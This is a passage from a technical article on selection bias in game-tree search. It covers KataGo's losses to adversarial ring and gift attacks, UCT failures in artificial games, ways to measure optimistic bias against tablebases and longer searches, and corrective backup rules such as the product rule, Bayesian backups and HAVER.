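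Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits would cut independent noise by a factor of about 50, but here it lowered the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The figures for a million visits or more come from only 50 games each, and the one for 100,000 visits from 40.

The table shows that training on ring positions protects mainly against the shapes in the training data. KataGo's retrained networks almost never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker regained many of its wins, again by forming rings, which to a human look much like the old ones. The table can't be used to rank the programs by robustness, because they faced different attackers.

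These win rates also come from opponents that steer towards the network's worst errors. They show how large a shared error can be in a superhuman program, but give little evidence of how strongly errors at different leaves typically correlate in an ordinary game.

### Wrong values and moves that the search never tries

KataGo could lose these games because it misjudges the positions it searches or because it never searches the moves that matter. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the same confidence many moves after the position is beyond saving. In one game that a human expert won by copying the attack, the program could no longer save its ring at move 189 but resigned only at move 237. Between those moves there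 was no saving move for it to miss, so its confidence must have come from bad values or from missing the opponent's capturing moves.

Evidence from inside the network suggests that it misjudges the value of ring positions before any search takes place. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in a ring position with its activity after they changed one stone to break the ring. The activity differed most clearly in a few channels of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the activity of the same channels.

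More search helps, but the attacker's falling win rate alone doesn't prove it. A program with more visits might just create fewer rings, or behave less like the opponent the attacker trained against. To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and searched that position again.

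| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an early attacker, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits per move. The final attacker, which had trained against up to 131,072 visits, set longer traps. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came 8.4 moves after the last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier set. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

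No leaf reflects the true result until the search reaches the capture. Before then, the high values make the losing lines look attractive, so the search tends to spend few visits on moves that could prevent the capture. A value error can therefore also keep the search from exploring the right moves.

Another exploit seems to depend more on unsearched moves. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence that relies on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the attacker revives a group that had looked dead. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits per move, but it lost effectiveness faster than the ring attacks as visits increased. *Adversarial policies in Go* attributes the loss to too little search in that area to detect the danger. More visits can fix this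 directly, because the error disappears once the search reaches the right moves.

### When one reply decides the game

Averaging can fail even if every evaluation is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed this with artificial games in which every position is won for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If that player is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at 1 exactly one does.

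The table describes a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, in which the program is to move and has a winning position. It shows the share of positions below each move that are won for the program.

| Plies below the move | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
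| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The shares of won positions after the right and wrong moves converge because each player has as many losing moves as winning ones, and a breadth-first search scores them all. The difference between the shares halves with every ply while the number of positions doubles, so each ply adds only one more won position after the right move than after the wrong one. If the search scores ten levels after each move, including the position immediately after it, the right move has ten more won positions than the wrong one, out of 1,023 for each move.

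Even slight noise can hide a lead that small. Suppose won positions are worth 1 and lost ones 0, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the search scores every position once and picks the move with the higher average, its chances of choosing the better move are as follows.

| Levels scored | Positions below each move | Chance of picking the right move |
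|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 77% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 58% |

More evaluations do reduce the noise of the average, but the gap between the moves shrinks faster. With $b$ moves per position and critical rate $\gamma$, each ply multiplies the gap by

$$k=1-\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{b}$$

and the noise of the average by $1/\sqrt b$. Deeper search of this kind therefore makes decisions worse when $k$ is below $1/\sqrt b$. That happens at critical rates above 0.59 for two moves per position, and above 0.69 for five.

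Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT can fail in this way with a perfect evaluator if the critical rate is 1 and the exploration constant $c$ is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for a search of $N$ positions. Such a large constant forces the search to proceed breadth-first. The remaining lead is then so small that the choice can depend on which positions in the last, unfinished level the search happens to have scored. A minimax search with a perfect evaluator would always choose correctly, so averaging alone causes this failure. The condition is extreme, however. For 1,000 positions, $c$ would have to be about 8,500, compared with the usual 1.4. (The paper's closed formula for the share of won positions is slightly wrong and gives 150% at depth 0, but its step-by-step rules, which the table above uses, and its limiting values are correct.)

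In the experiments, the problem appeared at much lower constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, up to 50 plies deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 passes. They drew the evaluator's scores from the distributions they had measured for Stockfish, and varied the number of moves per position and the exploration constant. At a critical rate of 1, UCT chose worse moves with more search in every setting. At 0.9, the decline was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant. At 0.5, the decline almost vanished, as the calculation above would predict.

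Averaging accounts for only part of these results. Alpha-beta search also got worse with depth in the same games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above, because an imperfect evaluator causes minimax pathology there. In Pearl's board-splitting game, where minimax is pathological, UCT showed few signs of getting worse. Those games were small, though, because the program has to store the whole tree to know the right answer.

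Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether real games have such high critical rates by searching about 20,000 chess positions per sample with Stockfish and counting how many moves changed which side was ahead. In 40% to 50% of the positions, the rate was above 0.9. Positions from 36 plies into the game mostly had rates close to 0 or 1. But this method has no category for draws. If a position is slightly better for White, a move that makes it slightly better for Black counts as giving up a win, which inflates the rate in level positions. The artificial games also keep one rate throughout, while a chess game can alternate between critical and quiet positions.

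UCT has no prior over moves. A prior that usually favours the right move would keep the search from spreading its visits evenly. The results are most relevant to programs with a weak prior or a high exploration constant. They are also evidence against raising the constant as a general fix for searches that overlook good moves.

### Shallow traps

A losing move can be especially hard to detect by averaging if the refutation takes a few precise moves. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied such positions in 2010 and called them shallow traps. Nguyen and Ramanujan describe them as highly tactical positions, common in chess, in which the opponent has a short forced win. They also report the earlier finding that UCT tends to misjudge these positions.

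Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and the program has just blundered. One of the opponent's replies forces mate, because the opponent has exactly one mating move after anything the program plays. Of the 27,000 three-ply continuations, 30 end in mate. If those score −1 and all the others score 0, an even average over the continuations gives the position about −0.001, while a minimax search to the same depth gives it −1.

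UCT soon stops averaging evenly. Once a few passes have ended in mate, it sends more of them to the winning reply, but until then that reply looks no better than the other 29. A prior or evaluator that favours the attack shortens this delay, while one that rates the defender as safe lengthens it.

The ring attack includes traps of this kind. In six of the positions that Wang and colleagues examined, only three moves separated KataGo's last chance to win from the capture. KataGo found a winning move in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 100,000 and in five with 500,000. The sixth took 2.5 million visits. Averaging may have slowed the discovery, but a max backup could not have accounted for a capture that the search had not yet reached. With 200 legal moves per position, searching three plies ahead without pruning means checking eight million lines.

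## Measuring the bias in a game engine

The amount of selection bias in an engine depends on how its evaluator's errors vary between positions. No formula gives this variation, so a programmer has to measure the bias by comparing the engine's scores with a reference that had no influence on the search.

### What to record

The test searches a few hundred positions, ideally from different games, at several budgets each. For every search, the programmer records the root value $V(s)$, the chosen move $k$, the leaf $\ell$ at the end of the preferred line and the evaluator's score $v(\ell)$. A reference then supplies values $r$ for the leaf and for $s_k$, the position after the chosen move. All values are from the program's side.

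The leaf error is $v(\ell)-r(\ell)$ and the root error is $V(s)-r(s_k)$. The reference value of the best move, $r(s)$, serves only to record the cost of the choice, $r(s)-r(s_k)$, in a separate column. In a minimax search the root value is the leaf's score, so

$$V(s)-r(s_k)=\big[v(\ell)-r(\ell)\big]+\big[r(\ell)-r(s_k)\big].$$

The last bracket is the change in true value along the rest of the preferred line. It is positive if the line includes a mistake by the opponent, so a root score can be too high even when the evaluator scored the leaf correctly. With a mean backup, the root value averages many leaves and is lowered by inferior moves, so the two errors can differ widely.

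Averaging the errors with their signs kept measures the bias. In the king-and-rook experiment, the typical size of the error hardly changed with search depth, while the bias grew. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses squared errors to compare AlphaZero's values with exact ones across all legal positions of a game, but squaring removes the sign, so these errors don't show whether the values are too high or too low.

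An engine's printed output may not contain the numbers needed to measure the bias. Alpha-beta programs often print a shortened line of moves because they reuse stored results, and Stockfish's announcement of version 18 describes a search that adjusts evaluations using patterns it finds as it runs. Logging the leaf inside the search, with both its raw and adjusted scores, is safer.

### Budgets, last choices and visits

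Each search budget needs its own average error, because a mean backup can be too low after a short search and too high after a long one. Pooling the two could give an average near zero.

Splitting the results by who chose last above the leaf helps identify the cause. If errors are mostly independent, leaves should be overrated where the program chose last and underrated where the opponent did. Similar overrating in both groups suggests that the evaluator is too optimistic everywhere. The programmer has to count the plies to each leaf to tell who chose last, because engines extend some lines beyond the nominal depth.

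In Monte Carlo tree search, the last position of the preferred line often has only one visit, so the visit count of the line's first move better indicates how thoroughly the line was searched. If the error persists in heavily visited lines, the evaluator probably makes errors across whole subtrees.

### Randomly chosen leaves as a control

Part of the preferred leaf's error may be general optimism unrelated to selection. To measure that part, the programmer scores a second leaf from each search, one that the engine did not choose for its score. One way to get this leaf is to start at the root, pick moves at random according to the network's move probabilities, and stop at the same ply as the preferred leaf, so that the same player made the last move in both cases. Drawing a random leaf from the finished tree would be a weaker control, because Monte Carlo tree search adds positions mainly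 below moves that have scored well.

The two leaves should also have the same true result, because an evaluator with scores between −1 and +1 cannot overrate a won position or underrate a lost one. A good search reaches won positions more often than random moves do, so its preferred leaves would otherwise have more negative errors for that reason alone.

The selection bias is then the average difference between the preferred leaf's error and the control's.

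### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a programmer tests eight positions, each from a different game. The program chose the last move before each preferred leaf. All the leaves are exact draws, which are worth zero, so each score equals its error. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Position | Preferred leaf | Control leaf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
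| 2 | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| 4 | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| 5 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| 6 | +0.25 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| 7 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| 8 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Average | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The preferred leaves are too high by 0.12 on average, but 0.04 of that is general optimism. The estimated selection bias is 0.08. Its standard error comes from the spread of the differences $d_j$ around their average $\bar d$:

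$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j(d_j-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0680}{8\times7}}\approx0.035.$$

With only eight positions, a 95% interval runs from just below 0 to +0.16, so the test does not quite establish a bias. About 100 positions with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.01.

This formula assumes that the positions are independent, but positions from the same game have correlated errors. With ten positions per game and a correlation of 0.5 between their differences, 1,000 positions give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Averaging the differences within each game and computing the standard error from those averages accounts for this correlation.

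### Endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases are the best reference where they apply. They store the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. No move adds a piece to the board, so a tablebase that covers the root also covers every leaf below it. The engine needs to run without the tablebase during the test.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) tested Leela Chess Zero this way on endgames with three, four and five pieces. Haque kept only the positions in which the legal moves led to at least two different results, and Leela played one move in each. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that won slowly was not a mistake.

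| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The last column uses 830,716 test positions from a random sample of one endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen. A search of 400 simulations removed more than 95% of the mistakes, and increasing it to 1,600 removed two thirds of the rest. Drawn positions were harder, with an error rate of 0.105% at 1,600 simulations, compared with 0.011% for won positions.

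These figures count wrong moves, so they do not measure the selection bias in Leela's scores. The first row also tests a different part of the network from the rest, because Leela played the move with the highest probability when it did not search and used the network's position scores only when it did. Someone could log the leaf positions with their scores and use the same tablebases to calculate signed errors, but the results might not apply to positions with 20 or 30 pieces.

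Solved games offer exact values throughout the game, but the choice of test positions still matters. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared an AlphaZero-type program with a perfect Connect Four solver. The program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time in its own games, but in only 33 of 56 positions (58.9%) reached by random moves. The second figure has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The solver also scores faster wins higher, so some of the mismatches may be moves that win more slowly.

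### Longer searches

Outside solved positions, the easiest reference is a longer search by the same engine. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) reports Stockfish scores for all 960 starting positions of Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The position with the highest score at depth 30 scored +0.81 pawns for White, but only about +0.5 at depth 40. The average over all positions changed much less, so a general shift in scores does not explain the fall.

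The highest scores at depth 40 were again about +0.79, because other positions had moved to the top. Comparing the highest score at each depth would therefore have hidden almost all of the fall, so the comparison has to follow the position that the first search chose.

But a longer search shares the evaluator's errors, as in Coulom's comparison with doubled playouts. As with Double DQN's two networks, if the errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.8, the comparison would miss four fifths of the selection bias. In extreme cases, a long search is no better a guide than a short one. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced mate that Leela had not found after searching 60 million positions. Leela had used 92.5% of the search on one other move, and its highest estimate of the winning chances was 5.9%.

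Scores also change with depth for reasons unrelated to selection. *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017) reports that deeper search tends to raise the scores of won positions and lower those of lost ones. Even without selection bias, a deep reference would therefore make shallow scores look too low in won positions. Control leaves of similar value should show the same trend, so subtracting their error removes most of this effect.

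Two searches can pick the same move but give it different scores, so agreement on moves is a poor guide to agreement on scores. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) checked Stockfish 17 against known solutions and found depth 20 only marginally worse than depth 30. That supports using depth 20, which takes less computation, as a reference for the best move, but it doesn't show that the two depths give similar scores.

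One way to check for optimistic bias without an outside reference is to compare an engine's scores before and after it plays its recommended move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measured this change for Leela on 400,000 positions from a game database. If scores fall on average after the move, they were probably too high before it. With a mean backup, however, scores also tend to rise after the move because the inferior alternatives drop out of the average, and the two effects can cancel. The paper ran the same test on forced moves, which are a useful control because the engine has no choice at the root.

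### Game results

Playing games from the leaf estimates its value without relying on the evaluator's score, but a single result is very noisy. On a scale from −1 to +1, results have a standard deviation of about 0.7 if half the games are drawn. Measuring the average error of the preferred leaves with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 5,000 games, and the control leaves would need another 5,000.

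Selection can also bias the game results used as the reference. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten opening moves using 290 Stockfish games for each, so each win rate had a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In simulations where the true win rates also had a standard deviation of 3 points, the opening with the best results was truly the best only about 44% of the time. In the real games, 1.d3 looked weak. New games did not confirm this, though they could have missed a small deficit. A programmer who picks test positions because the engine's scores disagreed with the results should likewise measure the error against new games.

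Game results also depend on the players. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined online games from 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. After adjusting for the players' ratings, the typical position still favoured one side by about two percentage points. The imbalances in one group of accounts predicted those in a separate group, so they were not just noise. People choose their openings, and Park does not claim that the positions themselves cause the imbalance. But judged by these results, an engine that correctly scores such a position as equal would appear to be wrong by about 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1.

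For an engine that predicts results between players of its own strength, self-play games are a more suitable reference. Stockfish's developers use them to set the scale of its displayed scores, so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859* (2022). They refit this scale from time to time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update, based on two million games, that changed a displayed score of +0.78 to about +1.00. The update did not change how the engine plays, so comparing the two versions' displayed scores would show a 28% increase unrelated to search. Such a fit also compensates for the average selection bias in the games it uses, so root scores can be well calibrated even if the leaf scores are biased.

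### A separately trained evaluator

Double Q-learning counters this bias by scoring the chosen action with a second estimate, and the same method can directly test for selection bias in a game engine. If the search picked a leaf partly because the first evaluator overrated it, a separately trained evaluator should score that leaf lower on average.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, ran this test outside games. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. Their program alternated between estimating a Q-function for its current policy and changing the policy to favour actions with high estimates. Because it reused the same data each time, overrated actions stayed overrated and the policy moved towards them.

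Brandfonbrener and colleagues tracked 1,000 state-action pairs while training a policy to control a simulated running robot. At each saved stage of training, they ran the policy three times from every pair to estimate the true value. The Q-function used to optimise the policy overestimated these values on average. Q-functions trained from scratch on separate data, for the same policies, did not have this bias.

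However, the new Q-functions were not accurate. Their squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour, so comparing squared errors alone might not have revealed the difference. Three runs give a rough value for any one pair, but the noise mostly averages out over 1,000 pairs because it did not influence the policy.

For the corresponding test in a game engine, the programmer trains a second network from a new random start on different games. The programmer then scores each preferred leaf with both networks, takes the difference, and subtracts the average difference on the control leaves, in case one network is generally more optimistic. Errors that both networks share cancel out, so the result is usually an underestimate of the bias. For example, the Go programs that misjudged rings of stones would agree with each other about those positions, whatever their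 architecture. Leela and Stockfish are not fully independent either, because Stockfish's developers can now train its networks on more than 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data, according to Stockfish's announcement.

### Move accuracy against search budget

To find out whether a measured bias of 0.08 makes the engine play worse, the programmer plots the share of correct moves at each budget next to the average leaf error at the same budgets. The test should include only positions where the choice of move affects the result, as Haque's did, because accuracy is meaningless where every move leads to a draw.

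If accuracy keeps rising with more search while the leaf scores stay inflated, the benefits of search outweigh the harm from the bias. Haque's table shows accuracy rising, though without the matching score errors. If accuracy falls, more search is hurting the engine, but the cause could be minimax pathology or unfamiliar positions rather than the bias.

The conditions must be the same at every budget. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that its budget curve combines deeper search with more parallel processing, so the curve does not isolate the effect of depth. Haque ran Leela on a single thread.

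An average can also hide positions where extra search leads to a worse move. In one of Haque's five-piece positions, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then drawing moves until about 80,000, and then a winning move again. The programmer should therefore count the positions where extra search corrects the move separately from those where it makes the move worse.

In the spoiled positions, the evaluation errors after the right and wrong moves show what went wrong. In one pawn endgame, the network scored the position after a drawing move at +0.15 and the position after the winning move at +0.11. The search preferred the drawing move at 1,600 simulations and switched to the winning move at about 2,700. The network overrated the draw by 0.15 but underrated the win by 0.89, so the main fault was its failure to identify the win.

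A programmer can use a second network to test whether the search inflates some moves' scores more than others and so changes which move the engine picks. The programmer leaves the search unchanged, rescores the best leaf below each root move with the second network, and picks the move with the highest new score. If the two networks are about equally accurate and the new choice is correct more often than the original, the engine was probably choosing some moves because the search had found larger errors below them.

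## Backup and selection rules that correct for the bias

A programmer can correct a measured optimistic bias by changing how the search combines successors' values, adjusting the evaluator's scores before the search uses them, or changing how the program picks its final move. Several published corrections estimate the size of an error from visit counts. This works for random playouts but not for a fixed network, which makes the same error every time it evaluates the same position.

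### Combining scores as winning chances

Besides studying pathology, Nau tested a backup rule that Pearl had suggested as a cure for it. Each score becomes $P(s)$, the probability that position $s$ is a forced win for the program. If the program is to move, it needs one winning move. If the opponent is to move, every reply has to leave the program winning:

$$P(s)=\begin{cases}1-\prod_a\big(1-P(s_a)\big) & \text{if the program is to move}\\ \prod_a P(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move.}\end{cases}$$

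If the program has two moves with winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5, the position gets 0.8, while a max backup would give it 0.6. The higher figure is correct if both chances are accurate and independent.

The rule can be badly wrong when the moves' outcomes are not independent. For 30 moves that each have a 10% chance of winning, it gives a combined chance of 96%. But if all 30 depend on the same doubtful attack, they win or lose together, and the true chance is still 10%.

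Nau tried the rule on the random-board version of Pearl's game, where the final squares really are independent and minimax gets worse with depth. These are the chances of a correct decision with ten moves left and two options per move:

| Search depth | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| 7 | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 74.7% |

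In the version with similar siblings, which violates the independence assumption, the product rule was about as accurate as minimax.

The better decisions produced few extra wins. Over 3,200 random-board games at each search depth, the product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% against minimax. Nau explained why the margin was only four points at depth 6. The product rule decides better with ten, nine and eight moves left, but after that both programs can search to the end of the game and play perfectly. Because the players alternate, the product-rule player makes two of these decisions when moving first and only one when moving second. This gives a predicted win rate of 53.9%, close to the observed 54.0%. With an evaluator designed to be closer to the true winning chances, the product rule won between 50.1% and 54.9%.

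The product rule also prevents alpha-beta pruning, because every leaf affects the result. In the earlier example of a four-ply search with 36 moves per position, the program must score 1.7 million leaves instead of about 2,600.

### Passing error rates up the tree

In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) back up a verdict of win or loss together with the probability that it is wrong. The search also evaluates each position above the leaves directly, which gives a second verdict and error probability. It keeps whichever result has the lower error probability, whether or not the two verdicts agree.

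Suppose the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, the program can play B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each. Both positions after B look won for the program, so the search result for B is a win. That result is wrong if either score is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. The program therefore uses the evaluator's direct score of B, which is also a win but is wrong only 10% of the time. After C, one reply looks won for the opponent and the other doesn't, so the search result for C is a loss. The program keeps this result because its error rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, slightly lower than the direct score's 10%. The root is then a win through B, which is wrong only if B's result is wrong and C's is right. This happens 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1% of the time. Without the direct scores, the root's error rate would be 17.3%.

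Wilson and colleagues compared error-minimizing minimax with minimax and the product rule on 10,000 random boards, using an artificial evaluator with exactly this 10% error rate. Only error-minimizing minimax did not get worse with deeper search. But the evaluator returns only a win or a loss, and if those enter the product rule as 1 and 0, the rule reduces to minimax. Entering them as 0.9 and 0.1 would have been a fairer test.

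With an evaluator that counts the winning squares left on the board, the product rule did slightly better than error-minimizing minimax, and both clearly beat ordinary minimax, even in the game with similar siblings. Nau had found no such gap in that game. A likely reason for the difference is rounding, which can make minimax pathological on its own. Wilson and colleagues rounded the evaluator's scores to win or loss, as their method requires, and mention keeping the unrounded scores only for the product rule.

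Wilson and colleagues list the obstacles to using the method in a real game. A real evaluator's errors in related positions are not independent. The method also needs error rates, which they obtained by solving many complete games. Finally, they saw no equivalent of alpha-beta pruning, so in a game without pathology the method would search less deeply and gain little.

### Backing up means and variances

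Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2010), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give every position a probability distribution over its true value. At a leaf, the playout results update a prior, which shrinks the average as described earlier for a single choice. Higher up, the program computes the distribution of the largest of the successors' true values, or of the smallest if the opponent is to move. Storing only a mean and a variance for each position keeps this fast. For two moves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the mean of the larger value is

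$$\mu_1\Phi(\alpha)+\mu_2\Phi(-\alpha)+d\,\varphi(\alpha),\qquad d=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2},\quad \alpha=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{d}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the probability that the first move is truly better. The last term is positive because the player to move benefits from whichever move turns out to be better. A similar formula gives the variance. With more than two moves, the program combines two, treats the result as a normal distribution, and combines that with the next.

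The means in this formula must already include the prior. If a program instead uses raw playout averages for two drawn moves with equal noise $\sigma$, it adds an uncertainty bonus to averages that already contain the selection bias. The result is too high by $0.80\sigma$ on average, compared with $0.56\sigma$ for an ordinary max backup.

Tesauro and colleagues also changed the selection rule, replacing the average and the visit-based margin with the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. They tested it on artificial trees whose leaves return 1 or 0 with fixed, independent probabilities. The table gives the number of playouts needed for the chosen root move to be, on average, within 0.01 of the best one. The prior for the leaf probabilities was uniform between 0 and 1. This was correct for the first pair of columns, but in the second pair the true probabilities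 clustered around 0.5.

| Plies | Moves per position | UCT, correct prior | Bayesian, correct prior | UCT, wrong prior | Bayesian, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 480 | 290 | 1,990 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 20 | 13,390 | 3,090 | 49,210 | 15,650 |
| 4 | 5 | 7,330 | 2,670 | 25,170 | 11,720 |
| 5 | 5 | over 1,000,000 | 8,330 | 78,890 | 33,900 |

UCT uses no prior, and its two columns differ only because the second set of trees has smaller gaps between moves. The Bayesian search kept an advantage even with the wrong prior. Its values were three to five times as accurate as UCT's in the smallest tree, but accuracy explains only part of the gain. When the program used Bayesian values to choose the final move but used UCT to direct the playouts, it did much worse than the full Bayesian search.

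The extra arithmetic slows the Bayesian search. In the two-ply tree with 20 moves, it ran about 7,300 playouts per second, while UCT ran about 60,000. At those speeds, UCT would reach the target accuracy in 0.22 seconds and the Bayesian search in 0.42. If each playout takes a tenth of a millisecond, which Tesauro and colleagues consider typical of 9×9 Go, UCT would need 1.6 seconds and the Bayesian search 0.7.

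Coulom objected that formal methods in Go assume independent errors, and his objection applies to this method too. The formula above partly answers it because it can include a correlation between siblings, but the objection still holds in Go. Tesauro and colleagues report that crude correlation models, such as one fixed correlation for all positions, gave no advantage over UCT in that game. They knew of no way to estimate the right correlation for each position automatically and called this the main obstacle to using their method in Go.

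### The weighted estimator and HAVER

Other methods estimate the best move's value from the moves' averages, without a prior. The weighted estimator, which D'Eramo, Restelli and Nuara studied in 2016, multiplies each average by the estimated probability that the move is the best one and adds up the results. For two moves, this is the Bayesian formula without its last term. If both moves lead to a draw and are equally noisy, the estimate is too high by $0.40\sigma$ on average, about 30% less than the max backup's bias. If one move is clearly better, its weight is close to 1, so the estimate is close to that move's average.

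Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025) argue in *HAVER* that earlier work on such estimators studied bias and variance separately and never showed a better rate of total error than taking the highest average. Their method, short for "head averaging", averages only the moves that might be best. Let move $i$ have average $x_i$ over $N_i$ playouts, and let $\gamma_i$ be a margin of error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_i}$.

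1. The program finds the pivot, the move with the highest lower confidence bound $x_i-\gamma_i$. A high average from a few playouts has a wide margin, so it rarely wins this comparison.
2. It forms a candidate set of all moves whose average is at least the pivot's lower bound and whose margin is at most 1.5 times the pivot's. The second condition excludes moves with far fewer playouts.
3. It returns the average of the candidates, weighted by their playout counts.

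Nguyen and colleagues compare HAVER's estimate with that of an oracle, an imaginary estimator that knows which move is best and reports that move's average. The oracle's mean squared error is proportional to $1/N_1$, where $N_1$ is the number of playouts of the best move. They prove that HAVER's error is never worse than this, apart from logarithmic factors. The highest average has no such guarantee, because its error depends on the move with the fewest playouts. If all moves have $N$ playouts, $K^*$ of them tie for best and the others are far enough behind, HAVER's error falls to about $1/(K^*N)$.

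Suppose two moves both lead to a draw, so their true value is 0, and each playout scores +1 or −1. If one move has 10,000 playouts and the other has 100, the oracle is typically off by 0.01 and the highest average by 0.07. HAVER excludes the move with 100 playouts and matches the oracle. With 30 drawn moves and 100 playouts each, HAVER averages all 30 and is typically off by 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the oracle and 0.21 for the highest average.

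The next table applies the backup rules to a position from the discussion of shrinkage. Move A averages +0.28 over 25 playouts and move B +0.20 over 400. The prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, shrinks these averages to +0.06 and +0.16. The last column adds a poor move C, which averages −0.40 over 200 playouts.

| Backup | Calculation for A and B | Value | Value with C |
|---|---|---|---|
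| Max | higher of the two averages | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Mean | (25 × 0.28 + 400 × 0.20) / 425 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Weighted estimator | 0.65 × 0.28 + 0.35 × 0.20 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| HAVER | B only, since A has too few playouts | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian | 0.85 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.23 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

If the prior is right, +0.17 is the correct expected value of the best move. The max backup relies on A's 25 playouts, and C lowers the mean. HAVER handles A well but does not exclude C, because the margins in its proof are extremely conservative. B's margin is more than one point, so C's average of −0.40 is still above B's lower bound. With 30 moves, excluding a move that is worse by 0.2 takes about 31,000 playouts per move.

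Nguyen and colleagues tested a practical version that estimates the noise from the data. In a simulation of advertisements with unknown click rates, it had a lower error than taking the highest average, the double estimator from Q-learning and the weighted estimator. They did not compare it with the plain average of all the advertisements, which might also have done well because the click rates were so close together.

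Their tree-search experiment did include the plain average. An agent must cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes, and earns a reward of 10 if it reaches the far corner within 40 steps. HAVER earned more than both the mean and the max backup at every budget tested, from 32 to 256 simulations on a 4×4 grid and from 600 to 1,000 on an 8×8 grid. The task has no opponent. The proof doesn't cover it because the theory requires independent samples from fixed distributions, and the values in a search tree change as the tree grows. Nguyen and colleagues list removing this assumption as future work.

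*Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) presents *SmoothCruiser*, a planning algorithm that replaces the maximum with a smooth function, $\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the amount of smoothing. The algorithm first makes rough estimates of all the moves, uses them to pick one move at random with a preference for high values, and then corrects the result with a fresh sample of that move. Because the function is smooth, an error in the rough estimates affects the expected result only through its square. However, the algorithm solves a different problem, which rewards players for keeping their choices random. With 30 drawn moves and $\lambda=0.1$, the smooth function gives the position +0.34 even if every estimate is exact, which is more than the +0.20 bias of a max backup with a noise of 0.1.

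### Learning the network's errors during a search

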